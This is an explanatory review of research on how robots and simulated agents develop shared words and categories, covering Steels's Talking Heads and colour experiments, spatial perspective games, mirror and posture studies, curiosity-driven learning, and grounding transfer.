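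According to the project's web page, VUB AI Lab's *How do words get their meanings?*, the experiment was meant to test whether the mechanisms given to the agents were enough for them to develop adequate languages and categories. It was also meant to test whether these languages would survive changes in the surroundings, an influx of new agents, and contact with people.

At first the agents did badly. Steels wrote to his colleagues that the cameras were out of adjustment, that the software mistook patches of reflected light for objects, and that even people couldn't have played the game with shapes as complicated as those on the Paris board. He simplified the board, and then he and Frédéric Kaplan, of Sony's laboratory in Paris, found that the program hearers used to work out where the speaker was pointing did not work at all. They repaired it on 29 June, and by that evening the agents in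 Paris were quickly building a successful vocabulary. The team had changed several things at once, so the episode does not prove that pointing made the difference.

In a simulation reported in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues had twenty agents play 20,000 games about ten meanings, and varied how often the pointing went wrong. When pointing was very unreliable, no common vocabulary formed. When the researchers made it more reliable, the agents formed one. The researchers then made pointing unreliable again, and the agents still understood each other nearly as well as before, because the words were well established by then. A language of this kind therefore needs reliable pointing to start but depends on it much less afterwards.

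Over four months the agents played 400,000 games. Their number rose to just under 2,000, and they created 8,000 words and 500 concepts. The success rate was between 70% and 80% for most of the first 200,000 games. A hearer that pointed at random in a scene with three shapes would have been right a third of the time. These totals are approximate, because Steels's 2001 article gives close to half a million games and a core vocabulary of 300 words, while the other accounts give a core vocabulary of 100.

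Eight thousand words for 500 concepts makes sixteen words for each, but most words soon died out. Eight of them accounted for about 80% of all use:

| Meaning | Word |
|---|---|
| top | gorewa |
| bottom | down |
| left | wogglesplat |
| right | sesubipu |
| red | rouge |
| green | kazozo |
| blue | wegirira |
| light | empty |

Of the eight most common words, "down", "rouge" and "empty" obviously came from people. "Wogglesplat" probably did too, since the agents' own words in the published examples alternate consonants and vowels. Steels was teaching his agents "rouge" in the first week because he had noticed that "green" apparently meant red. The human participants had less control over meanings, because an agent that heard "rouge" still had to find its own category for the word. For a while, some agents used "red" and "yellow" to mean "left".

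A second run lasted from January to August 2000, with new sites in Cambridge and London among others, and smaller installations followed. According to Steels and colleagues, people launched close to 6,000 agents in all, and about 300,000 visitors saw the installations. So many new agents arrived at the start of the second run that no shared language could form, though one eventually did. Steels and Belpaeme later found the same effect of rapid turnover in their colour simulation, where they replaced one agent in a population of five after every 1,000, 200 or 20 games. At moderate rates the newcomers learned the existing words and categories, but communication became unstable when replacement was too fast.

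The Talking Heads experiment answered the project's questions fairly well. The method worked with real cameras and poor lighting, and the vocabulary lasted even as newcomers kept joining. But Steels admits that running the experiment left too few people to gather and analyse the data properly. The public run also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the language contributed to the agents' categories.

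### What talking did to the colour categories

The colour simulation allows that comparison. Ten agents again saw four Munsell chips at a time, but they now played guessing games. A category gained weight when it led to successful communication, as it did for successful discrimination. Words therefore influence the categories, because an agent is more likely to keep and reuse a category that others understand.

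Steels and Belpaeme report that communicative success rose to as much as 90%, compared with 25% for a hearer choosing at random among four chips. It never reached 100%, because some chips lie near the border between two colour categories and two agents may categorise them differently, as people sometimes do.

The category variance, which measures how far the agents' categories differ, fell sharply:

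| How the agents got their categories | Variance within populations | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without language | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Genetic evolution | 0.4 or less | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Learning with language | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

Without language, agents in the same population were no more alike than agents in different populations, apart from a small artefact of the formula. With language, the differences between populations were at least seven times as large as the differences within them. The artefact changes the within-population figures by only about a tenth, so it cannot explain this gap. Each population had agreed on a different way of dividing up the colours.

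The fall from about 9 to below 1 is harder to interpret. The variance between populations also dropped by about half, which conversation can't explain, because agents in different populations never spoke to one another. Part of the reason may be that the measure is only relative and falls when agents have more categories. Its values also differ between studies: in a later experiment by Joris Bleys, of the Brussels laboratory, populations of twenty identical agents that also played guessing games had an average variance of 3.18, several times the figure in the original study. The comparison of variance within and between populations in the same set of runs is therefore the best evidence that talking aligned the categories.

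Bleys ran his experiment to answer Kimberly Jameson's objection that the agents all saw colours in the same way. In five other populations, he randomly varied each agent's colour perception, with a standard deviation of 10 on each of the three coordinates. These agents communicated as successfully as those with identical perception, although their variance was twice as high, at 6.45. Agents can evidently agree on words without having the same categories, at least when their perception differs by much less than the 50 units that separated the chips in the main study.

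Steels and Belpaeme conclude that the Sapir-Whorf thesis, that the language people speak influences their concepts, is feasible in principle. They also argue that agents should learn words and categories together, because agents that first learn categories alone and name them afterwards end up with categories too different for good communication. This argument is convincing for robots, though the alternatives tested were simple. The model shows only that language could influence people's concepts.

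In a commentary, Michael Webster and Paul Kay pointed out that Steels and Belpaeme's simulation did not match human data. When speakers of one language choose the best example of a colour word, their choices vary more than the averages for different languages do. The simulation produced the reverse, with close agreement inside a population and large differences between populations. Steels and Belpaeme accepted the finding and narrowed their claim. They replied that their populations should stand for small groups who talk to each other often, such as a family or a team of architects, and not for whole languages. They predicted that the categories of people in such groups would converge, but had almost no data to test this.

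Paul Vogt and Andrew Smith doubted that learners need to know whether communication succeeded. They proposed that a learner could instead hear a word in many situations and work out which feature those situations have in common. Children rarely have their words corrected, which seems to favour this view. Steels and Belpaeme answered that the feedback in their game concerns the outcome, not the choice of words. For example, a mother who asks for a cookie and gets a doll will respond to the mistake. They added that when Steels and Kaplan tried learning without such feedback on real robots, the robots formed categories but did not share them well enough to communicate. That result counts against Vogt and Smith's method for robots, though children may have other ways of finding out what people mean.

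### Naming and language

In his commentary, Harnad questions whether the guessing game has anything to do with language. He thinks our ancestors never faced such a task, and that if they had, it would not have led them to language. If the purpose of words were to show someone which of several visible objects you have in mind, he says, pointing would have been enough.

In Harnad's view, language evolved because it gave people a new way to acquire categories. Other animals have to learn by trial and error which mushrooms are poisonous. A person can learn it from a description if the words in it already have meaning for them. This requires combining words, as in his earlier example of the zebra as a horse with stripes. The colour agents have one word for each category and cannot describe one category in terms of others.

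He also objects that the game requires agents only to tell things apart, not to categorise a thing they see alone. Animals and people learn to categorise from the consequences of mistakes, such as eating the wrong mushroom. In the guessing game, the only consequence is the result of the game.

Steels and Belpaeme replied that Harnad was criticising them for failing at something they had not attempted. They wanted to know how agents can coordinate categories well enough to communicate, and did not claim to explain how language in its full richness evolved. They defended the guessing game as a model of one basic function of language, which is to draw attention to something, as alarm calls already do. They argued that a word can also work better than pointing, because gestures are easy to misread and the listener may see the scene from a different place. They also held that categorisation always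 depends on a task and a context. For example, the word "yellow" does not help a listener pick out one mushroom if all the mushrooms are yellow.

The reply is fair about the aim of the study, but its main example supports Harnad. Steels and Belpaeme imagine two people hunting for mushrooms, one of whom says "don't eat the yellow ones", and call this a guessing game. The listener has to work out which mushrooms the speaker means, but also learns that they are bad to eat, which is the kind of instruction Harnad has in mind. An agent in the colour simulation could say only "yellow". The experiments explain how a group can come to share names, which Harnad also needs for his account, but leave open how names combine to tell someone something new.

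### Later naming games

Researchers still use the method. In its simplest form, the naming game, agents name objects directly and don't need categories. *PyFCG* (2025), which presents a Python version of the grammar software developed by Steels and his colleagues, includes this game as a tutorial, and the agents again end up with one name for each object. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses policies extracted from language models as the players.

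In other work, agents face the harder problem of forming their categories from continuous sensor values. Vogt had mobile robots play guessing games and claimed to have solved the physical version of the grounding problem. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) lists a paper by Jérôme Botoko Ekila, Jens Nevens and colleagues on conventions among agents "grounded in continuous worlds". Their agents build their own concepts and agree on words in pairs, without central control. The conventions hold up even when some agents have faulty or different sensors.

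*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses a game with rules very close to those of the guessing game, but neural networks replace the separate lists of categories and scored words that Steels gave his agents. Two networks, drawn from a population, see a scene in which every object is a list of real numbers. The speaker says one word, the listener picks an object, and both receive a reward if the choice is correct. The listener sees the objects in a different order from the speaker, so a word cannot mean "the third one".

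Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues in Japan have developed a version that needs no confirmation from the speaker. Two agents attend to the same object, and each has a statistical model that connects names with its own perceptions. The speaker proposes a name, drawn according to the probabilities in its model. The hearer compares how well this name and its current name fit its own perception of the object. If the proposed name fits better, the hearer adopts it. If the proposed name fits only half as well, the hearer adopts it half the time.

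This is the acceptance rule of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution. In the long run, how often the two agents use each name therefore matches the probability that a single observer with access to both agents' sensors would assign to it, although neither agent needs that access. This gives a mathematical reason why the agents should agree, whereas Steels and Belpaeme had to rely on simulations. It also partly supports Vogt and Smith, since the hearer never learns whether it guessed correctly. But the agents must already be attending to the same object, which pointing achieves in Steels' games.

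In some recent systems that resemble these games, the agents don't invent the words. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), researchers supply a set of artificial labels, and the agents learn from examples what the labels stand for and agree on how to use them.

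## What having a body adds

Steels's 2008 chapter described humanoid robots, Sony's 60-centimetre-tall QRIOs, that walked up to a table of colour samples and played the guessing game with them. In the discussion after Steels's talk, which the book also prints, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked what the body contributed to learning these categories. He said people could play the same game sitting round a table, which didn't seem to require embodiment in the sense other speakers had in mind. He suspected that the answer depended on which categories one wanted to learn.

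Simulated agents had already learned the colour game without bodies, so the robots' legs added little beyond getting them to the table. Steels replied that players round a table still need eyes and a way to point. He added that players with bodies see the world from different places, and that this is why languages have phrases such as "your left" and "my left".

### Two senses of embodiment

Computer scientists and patent lawyers use "embodiment" to mean the physical realisation of a method. In this sense, any computer that runs a program embodies it, and very different machines can embody the same program. Steels compares this to money. The euro replaced the franc, the lira and the Deutschmark overnight and the economy kept running, because money depends on agreements and institutions, not on what the coins are made of.

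Embodiment can also mean having a body, with sensors and motors for dealing with the world. Steels calls this a clear precondition for symbol grounding. He accepts that a human body probably allows some kinds of interaction that no other body does, so robots may never be very similar to people. He thinks they could still be intelligent, but in a different way.

Searle's claim that intentionality depends on the chemistry of the brain concerns embodiment in the first sense. Steels rejects it, arguing that the same process, even photosynthesis, can run in many materials. His own method relies on this principle, since his agents often took turns in the same robot bodies, as in the Talking Heads experiment, so that a few robots could serve a larger population.

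### Left and right from two places

The Talking Heads agents had a word for "left" although they had only cameras. In Steels's 2001 description, a figure counted as left if its horizontal position was below the average for the figures in view. Both cameras faced the same board, so what was on the left for one agent was on the left for the other. This isn't true of two robots that face each other, because one robot's left is the other's right.

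Steels and Loetzsch (2008), in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, studied spatial language with AIBOs, Sony's dog-like robots. Two AIBOs walked at random until each could see an orange ball and the other robot. A person then pushed the ball a short distance with a stick, and each robot tracked where it started and stopped. One robot described the movement to the other. The description had to be true of the latest movement but not of earlier ones.

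The agents began without words or categories. They had twelve channels, such as the ball's final left-right position and the change in its distance from the robot. They formed categories by cutting these channels in half, as the Talking Heads agents did, and one cut on each channel was always enough. The agents scored words much as in the guessing game, but in steps of 0.05.

Steels and Loetzsch gave some of the agents the ability to work out what the other robot saw. An agent estimated the other robot's position and direction from its own camera picture, then recalculated the path of the ball from there. The calculation is ordinary geometry. Let x be the distance ahead of me and y the distance to my left, and let the other robot stand at (a, b), turned by an angle θ from the way I face. A ball that I see at (x, y) is, for the other robot, at:

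x′ = (x − a) · cos θ + (y − b) · sin θ

y′ = −(x − a) · sin θ + (y − b) · cos θ

If the robots face each other from two metres apart, a is 2, b is 0 and θ is 180 degrees. A ball 0.5 metres ahead of one robot and 0.3 metres to its left is at (0.5, 0.3) in that robot's coordinates. In the other robot's coordinates, the ball is at (1.5, −0.3), which is 1.5 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the right.

| What the agents could do | Successful games |
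|---|---|
| Both saw through the same camera | about 90% |
| Each used its own camera and ignored the other's viewpoint | below 10% |
| Each used its own camera and could work out the other's view | about 90% |

In the last condition, the agents did not say whose viewpoint they were using, so the hearer tried the description from both. Steels and Loetzsch then made viewpoint part of the meaning that the speaker had to express, and the agents invented words for it. In one example, the ball ended up on the speaker's right. The hearer had seen the ball move left in both this event and the previous one, so it could not tell them apart by direction from its own viewpoint. The speaker described the event as "fupowi votozu", roughly "ends right, as I see it".

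Most viewpoint markers were separate words like "votozu", but some agents also had words that combined a direction with a viewpoint, as English does in "come" and "go". With markers, hearers had to work out the other robot's view much less often. Communication was slightly less successful at first, because the agents had more words to agree on, but in longer series it was about as successful as without markers.

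Nobody pointed at anything in this game, so the success rates need careful interpretation. A game succeeded if the hearer knew all the words and found the description true of the latest movement and not of earlier ones. The two agents could therefore succeed with different meanings. In one successful game, the speaker used "latawu" for "moves rightward" and the hearer took it to mean "ends right". Trying two viewpoints also gives the hearer two chances to find a fit, but this can at most double the success rate of a hearer who is guessing, so it doesn't explain a rise from below 10% to about 90%.

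Steels and Loetzsch averaged the shared-camera results over ten runs of 5,000 games. If a person had pushed the ball for every game, at one game a minute, that condition alone would have taken more than 800 hours, so the agents probably played many games with the same recorded movements. The recordings still came from real robots with poor cameras and unreliable estimates of each other's position. The result is good evidence that the method tolerates such errors, but not that two AIBOs could develop the language unaided in a room.

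Steels is right that the need for perspective comes from having a place in the world, but having a place requires much less than having a body. Neither robot did anything to the ball, and two fixed cameras on opposite sides of a table would have the same difficulty. Shapiro's players would have it too if they talked about left and right instead of colours.

### Directions without a viewpoint

Not every language relies on left and right. *Typological and Computational Investigations of Spatial Perspective*, by Loetzsch, van Trijp and Steels, describes Manam, whose speakers live on a small island and base their directions on the line between the sea and the interior. Where an English speaker might say that a car is to the left of a tree, a Manam speaker would say that it is on the seaward side, which stays true wherever the speaker stands. Two robots that could both locate the sea could use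 such a word without working out each other's view.

Loetzsch and colleagues see the variety among languages as strong evidence that people have no universal set of spatial categories. They still think speakers of every language must be able to take another person's viewpoint. The Japanese demonstrative "sono", for instance, refers to things near the hearer.

In *The evolution of grounded spatial language*, Spranger (2016) ran language games with humanoid robots on three kinds of spatial relation. "Near" and "far" depend on distance, "left" and "front" on a direction taken from an object or viewer, and "north" on a direction fixed by the earth. He also let different ways of describing space compete and studied how the surroundings affected the result, such as whether the robots had a landmark they could all use. Agents could either invent words for the object they were measuring from or settle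 on one standard landmark.

What counts as left of something depends on which way its front is. The robots in *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (2016) used their own fronts and treated front, back, left and right as angles from that direction. A camera also has a front, the direction it points, so "left" depends on a sensor with a position and a direction, whether or not the sensor is part of something that moves.

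### The robot in the mirror

Someone who understands an action phrase such as "raise your arm" can do it and recognise it when another person does it, although moving one's own arm feels very different from seeing someone else move theirs. Steels, Spranger and colleagues (2012), in *Emergent action language on real robots*, call the task of connecting these two experiences the mirror problem.

In *The robot in the mirror*, Steels and Spranger (2008) had two QRIO robots face each other and play an action game. One robot, the speaker, asked the other to take up a posture, such as stretching out both arms. If the speaker then saw the right posture, the game succeeded. Otherwise, it demonstrated the posture itself.

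At first, the robots had no words for postures and no information about what their own movements looked like from outside. The experimenter taught them to reach a posture by moving their limbs into it while they recorded their joint angles. To recognise a posture, a robot separated the other robot's upper body from the background and reduced its outline to seven numbers that describe its shape regardless of its size or position in the picture. The robot then compared these numbers with a prototype for each posture, much as the colour agents did with colours.

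In one version, each robot first stood in front of a mirror, took up its postures and saw what they looked like. Because all the robots had the same shape, a robot could use pictures of itself to recognise postures in others. In another version there was no mirror, and the robots had to learn the connection between postures and their appearance by talking.

A robot can learn what its own action looks like without seeing itself, by exchanging words with another robot. Suppose robot A has linked a word to the look of a raised left arm. A says the word to robot B, which tries an action. If A sees a raised left arm, it confirms success, and B strengthens its link between the word and that action. B can also link the word to how the posture looks in another robot, either when B is the speaker or when A demonstrates the posture after a failure. The word then connects B's action to how that action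 looks.

| | With a mirror | Without a mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 5 |
| Postures | 10 | 5 |
| Games until all succeeded | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| Games per agent | about 400 | about 1,600 |

In Steels and Spranger's *How Experience of the Body Shapes Language about Space*, agents without a mirror needed four times as many games each to learn half as many postures as agents with one. They were also a smaller group with fewer words, which should have made their task easier. The two versions differed in more than the mirror, so we can't say exactly how much it helped, but it must have helped a good deal.

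Robots without a mirror learned much faster when the hearer had a simple model of its own body, a stick figure on which it could simulate the effects of its motor commands. When the hearer saw a posture, it could use the model to work out which of its actions would produce that posture. The designers had supplied part of the connection between seeing a posture and producing it, which the other robots had to learn.

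A robot can learn what its movements look like through language, but it can also learn this without language, as the mirror version shows. According to Inverse's *Mind's Eye*, engineers later built a robot arm that moved its joints at random in front of five cameras and learned, without words or other agents, to predict the space its body would occupy.

### Postures and objects

English speakers say that a bottle stands on a table and a sheet of paper lies on it. Dutch speakers even say that a town hall "lies" on the market square, while in French the sentence about the paper sounds ridiculous. Steels and Spranger tried to reproduce how posture words are extended to objects, using another type of humanoid, the Humboldt A-series. These robots moved randomly in front of a mirror, without an experimenter moving their limbs, and an algorithm grouped the resulting joint angles and pictures into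 postures.

The agents played 1,000 action games and agreed on words for the postures. They then mixed in games about blocks and cones that stood or lay on the ground. An agent reduced the outline of each object to the same seven numbers and found the posture it most resembled. If one object looked more like a standing robot and the other like a robot lying down, the agent could use its old words to tell them apart. Success did not drop when the new games began.

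Loetzsch and Spranger (2009), in *The Semantics of SIT, STAND, and LIE Embodied in Robots*, describe this extension as a metaphor and connect it to theories of how people relate movement to vision. But the agents transferred only the visual part of the category. Steels and Spranger note that standing also involves balance, effort and a relation to the horizontal, and that they left these out. A vision system trained to sort pictures of robots by outline could have described the blocks equally well. A stronger test would use a case where the feel of a posture matters, such as an object that looks upright but is about to fall over.

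### Posture and the learning of words

The body can also affect how a learner attaches a word to a category unrelated to the body. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (2015), Morse, Benitez and colleagues tested this on the humanoid robot iCub and then on toddlers. The team included Tony Belpaeme, who had worked with Steels on the colour study, the psychologist Linda Smith and the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi.

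One robot had separate networks for words, for how objects looked, and for its posture, meaning the angles of its eyes, head and torso. Words and objects had no direct connection, so a word could activate the robot's representation of an object only through a posture linked to both.

Morse and colleagues used a task psychologists had devised for infants. The robot turned to look at a red ball on one side of a table and a yellow cup on the other, twice each. The experimenter then removed both, drew the robot's attention to the side where one of them had been, and said "modi". After showing the objects again in their old places, the experimenter put them together in a new place and asked for the modi. A random choice would be right half the time.

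The researchers ran 20 freshly initialised copies of the network in each of five experiments. In one, the robot switched between sitting and standing only for the naming step. For the infant version, they tested 64 children aged about 16 months, 16 in each of four experiments. The children sat or stood on a parent's lap, and the experimenter tapped a bucket containing the hidden toy while saying "modi".

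| Posture while hearing the word | Robot, correct choices | Toddlers, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same as when seeing the objects | 71% | 71% |
| Different | 42% | 41% |

Both the robot and the children chose the right object more often than chance only when the posture stayed the same. The robot also failed when the objects swapped sides during the first two presentations, choosing correctly 46% of the time, because neither side was consistently paired with one object.

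A change of posture can also help. In another pair of experiments, the experimenter named an object in plain view, but on the side where the other object had been. Toddlers whose posture stayed the same picked the wrong object more often than chance. The robot also tended to pick the wrong object, but not reliably (Morse and colleagues give its score as 42% in one place and 36% in another). When the robot changed posture for the naming, it scored 61%. The children also did better when their posture changed, though neither they nor the robot did reliably better than chance.

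The robot's results were unsurprising because its designers had made posture the only link between a word and an object. The exact match at 71% also means little, because Morse and colleagues chose the learning rate that best fitted the children's scores. A much higher rate gave the same pattern, however. The children's results are more informative, because the researchers predicted from the robot that a change of posture would disrupt the children's learning, and it did. Each group had only sixteen children, and Morse and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. For instance, moving from sitting to standing might have distracted the children, although this would not explain why the change helped in the other task.

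The robot distinguished the red ball from the yellow cup by colour, which a camera can do without a body. Posture mattered because it let the robot connect things it had seen and heard at different times.

### Which categories need a body

Shapiro's guess was largely right. For colours, sizes and shapes, an agent needs only a camera, and in the colour study even simulated vision was enough. For left and right, it needs a sensor with a position and direction, and to talk to agents elsewhere, it also needs a way to account for their positions and directions. For actions, it needs a body that can perform them. An agent with only a camera could learn to recognise and name a raised arm, but it could not raise one when asked. The robots' category of a raised arm includes a record of joint angles that can reproduce the posture, which vision alone would not supply.

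This is a modest role for the body, since some philosophers hold that only a living body can give an agent meanings of its own. The robots learned postures that they didn't need for any purpose of their own.

It is also unclear how much of the result depends on physical robots. A simulated robot with joints could presumably learn to link its actions to their appearance, and the QRIO robots' stick figure was already a small simulation of this kind. Steels and Loetzsch argue that only real robots can seriously test whether a method copes with errors in perception. Researchers can add random errors to a simulation, as Bleys did with colour vision, but they have to choose the kinds of error in advance. Real cameras produce errors that nobody planned, such as the patches of reflected light that the Talking Heads software mistook for objects.

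## Learning in stages, by curiosity and with a teacher

The robots described so far mostly learned one kind of thing at a time, such as colours, directions or postures, and their designers decided which. Children's abilities depend more on one another. Children usually learn to roll over before they crawl and sit, and they try to stand only once they can do these things. Researchers in epigenetic robotics expect that what a robot learns first will also shape what it can learn next.

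Roboticists often arrange the steps of learning by hand. To teach a robot grammar, for instance, they start with sentences of a few words and add complications such as subordinate clauses later. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argue that this is impractical for a robot that should learn thousands of tasks over its life, because somebody has to design easier versions of every task and a separate reward for each. People also misjudge what is easy for a machine, so a simplified task may be harder. They propose a robot that chooses for itself what to practise next.

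### Rewarding progress

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that people and animals explore for the sake of exploring, not only to get food or stay safe. Engineers can give a robot a comparable drive by having it predict what its sensors will register after each action. A simple rule is to reward the robot for large errors, since they mean it still has something to learn. But a robot that follows this rule may keep running into a wall at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce.

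Oudeyer and colleagues reward the agent for learning progress, which is roughly its past prediction error minus its present error. A familiar activity gives no reward because the error is already low, and a hopeless one gives none because the error stays high.

Progress can only be measured within one kind of activity, however. Suppose a robot is bad at predicting what happens when it grips an object and good at predicting what happens when it turns its head. If it stops gripping and turns its head, its error falls at once, although it has learned nothing. The robot has to compare its errors in similar situations without being told which situations are similar.

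The algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, deals with this by dividing the robot's experience into regions. For each action, the robot records what it sensed beforehand, what it did and what it sensed afterwards. At first, all the records belong to one region. When a region has collected about 250 records, the robot splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. The Talking Heads agents always cut their channels in the middle, whereas this robot cuts where the consequences of its actions change. Its regions are also categories, but of whole situations rather than objects.

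Each region has its own predictor, which in these experiments looks up the most similar records and expects the same outcome. After every action, the robot adds the squared error of the prediction to the region's list, and then calculates:

progress = (average error 15 predictions ago) − (average error now)

Each average covers about 25 predictions in the same region, which smooths out chance fluctuations. To choose an action, the robot lists candidates, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random so that it also collects records from regions it would otherwise neglect.

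Here is an example with invented numbers for three regions:

| Region | Average error 15 predictions ago | Average error now | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pure chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A robot that seeks progress chooses the learnable region and leaves it when its error stops falling, so its behaviour falls into stages. If it sought out errors instead, it would choose the region where outcomes are random and stay there.

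Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds, in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict how far it would be from the toy. Sounds in one third of the frequency range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in another third made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on how the robot drove its wheels. Any other sound sent the toy off at random. The robot began without this information. It tried everything for 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, and later moved on to those that made the toy stop. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

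In 100 repetitions, curious robots mastered the hard but learnable case about 2.6 times as fast as robots that acted at random, and made slightly better predictions by the end. The random robots were ahead at first because the curious ones were still working on the easy case.

### The Playground Experiment

For their main test, Oudeyer and colleagues put a real AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and one it could set swinging by hitting it. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, hit with a leg, and crouch and bite. Five numbers set the details of these actions, such as the direction of its gaze and the strength of the blow. After each action, the robot received three yes-or-no readings: whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

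The robot's program did not specify how its actions and these readings were related, so the robot had to learn that biting produces a result only when aimed at the right toy. Hitting was harder still. The sensor that detects swinging is in the head, so the robot had to look at the toy while hitting it. Random actions would rarely have succeeded at either.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot went through this sequence:

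1. It tried all its actions about equally often, usually without seeing a toy.
2. It stopped biting and hitting and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It hit in all directions.
5. It looked around one of the toys, so that the toy kept entering and leaving its view.
6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, often successfully.
7. It hit the other toy while looking at it, and often set it swinging.

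Each run on the robot took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on the recordings, and did 200 more runs in simulation. In 34% of these, the robot first concentrated on looking, then bit and hit without a target, and then bit and hit the right targets. Every simulated robot reached a period of regular successful biting, and 78% reached a period of regular successful hitting. Some robots took up hitting before biting, as some infants crawl before they sit.

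Nobody programmed this order, but much of it follows from the design. Looking requires the robot to set two numbers, biting three and hitting four, so the activities become harder to predict in that sequence. The later stages depend only partly on the earlier ones. The robot uses its records of undirected biting to separate off the region where biting works, so that stage does prepare the next. But each region has its own predictor, and what the robot learns about looking does not make it better at predicting bites. The play mat also returned to its resting state after every action, so the robot never had to do one thing to make another possible.

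Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their robot considered only the next reward and say they did not intend it as a model of child development. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) applied the idea to language by placing a robot with the same kind of drive among objects that could communicate and objects that could not. They offered the experiment in support of the hypothesis that children discover communication by exploring and playing.

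### Matching challenge to skill

Steels worked on a similar drive at around the same time. He calls it the autotelic principle, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". In *The Architecture of Flow*, Steels takes the idea from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied painters, rock climbers, surgeons and others who put great effort into difficult activities, often without reward in money or status. He found that people enjoy such activities when the challenge matches their skill, but become anxious when it is too great and bored when it is too small. Since practice raises skill, a person who wants the experience again has to look for something harder.

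To give an agent this motive, Steels adds to the usual design ways for it to track its own skill, estimate how difficult a situation is, and compare both with its past average. The agent can also change the difficulty by looking for different surroundings or attempting more with what is in front of it. A vision system, for example, might detect only vague outlines or try to recognise every object in the scene and how the objects are related. When choosing an action, the agent considers the balance between challenge and skill as well as usefulness, so it may prefer a less useful action that exercises it more. Steels also found that agents occasionally had to disturb the levels they had set themselves, or they settled for a balance well below what they could have reached.

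The principle also covers social interaction, which the curious robot lacks. When two agents interact, the more able one may have to lower its level so that the other can cope, while the less able one has to improve to keep up. Steels thinks that agents can raise each other's abilities in this way.

The curious robot and the autotelic agent both look for activities that are neither too easy nor too hard. The curious robot chooses among the activities its body and surroundings offer, whereas the autotelic agent can also make an activity harder. The evidence for the curious robot is better. Oudeyer and colleagues compared it with random behaviour and counted its stages over many runs, while Steels's essay describes his models in outline and gives no success rates. A separate question is whether the goals an agent sets in this way are its own, given that somebody programmed the motive.

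### Learning with a teacher

A robot on its own may form good categories, but it cannot find out what people call them. *AIBO's First Words* (Steels and Kaplan, 2000) describes experiments in which a person taught an AIBO the names of objects. Unlike the Talking Heads agents, which faced a board and had nothing else to do, the AIBO could move about freely and had more than a thousand behaviours, so getting its attention was a large part of the lesson. The robot also had to cope with speech recognition errors.

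Steels explains that if a person holds up an object and says "Look, wrob", the robot can work out from the game that "wrob" is the name of that object. If the robot later gives the wrong name or picks the wrong object, the person corrects it.

For this work, Steels and his colleagues replaced the halving of ranges with a memory of views. The robot stores pictures of objects with their names and gives a new picture the name of the stored one most like it. Suppose it has stored several views of a ball and a box, then sees the ball in poor light and calls it a box because one of the box pictures is the closest match. When the person says "ball", the robot stores the dim view under that name, so it has a better chance of recognising the ball in poor light next time.

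The resulting category can contain views that look quite different, because the person gave them all the same name. Steels similarly notes that people use the word "red" for a fire truck, a bottle of wine and a tomato, although the three reflect light very differently. A program that only groups similar pictures may sort them by lighting and separate the dim view of the ball from the bright ones. This helps to explain why robots could not communicate when Steels and Kaplan had them learn without feedback.

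Steels' own objection to robots that learn a human language implies that the AIBO is a weaker example than the Talking Heads agents of a machine that makes its own meanings. But the AIBO still has to find its own way to recognise what the person names.

Researchers have continued to study this kind of interactive teaching, including for skills that involve no words. *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid robot, Torobo, that learns to reach for a red cylinder, lift it and put it back in the centre of its workspace. A tutor can intervene while the robot is moving, and the robot adjusts its behaviour as it goes. The study concludes that learning is stable when the robot and tutor jointly develop their way of interacting.

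### New words from old ones

A teacher can also describe something the learner has never experienced, as in Harnad's example of the zebra. Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, tested whether robots could learn actions this way. In the process they call grounding transfer, a new word gains a connection to perception and action because the words that define it already have one.

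The researchers used two simulated robots, each with wheels and two arms. One robot, the demonstrator, performed actions they had programmed, and the other, the imitator, learned them. The imitator's small neural network received the name of an action and produced the forces for the robot's joints. Its training had three stages, and each later stage depended on the earlier ones.

In the first stage, the imitator learned eight basic actions with names such as CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and MOVE_FORWARD. It received each action's name while the demonstrator performed it. At every moment, the program estimated which forces would bring the imitator's joints closer to the demonstrator's and trained the network to produce them.

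In the second stage, the imitator received descriptions of five new actions, one of which was "GRAB is CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM". In the third it learned three more that built on the second stage, such as "CARRY is MOVE_FORWARD and GRAB". It learned GRAB as follows:

1. The network receives the word CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and produces the forces for that action. The robot stores them without moving.
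2. The network receives the word GRAB, and the program adjusts its connections so that its output moves towards the stored forces.
3. The robot repeats both steps with CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM.

The imitator so far learns from its own earlier responses and never watches the demonstrator grab anything. Cangelosi and Riga then gave it each name alone and compared its final posture with the correct one. The errors below are root mean square differences in joint angle, averaged over ten runs with different starting networks.

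| Actions | Number | How the robot learned them | Final posture error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | by imitation | 0.08 |
| Combining basic actions | 5 | from descriptions | 0.05 |
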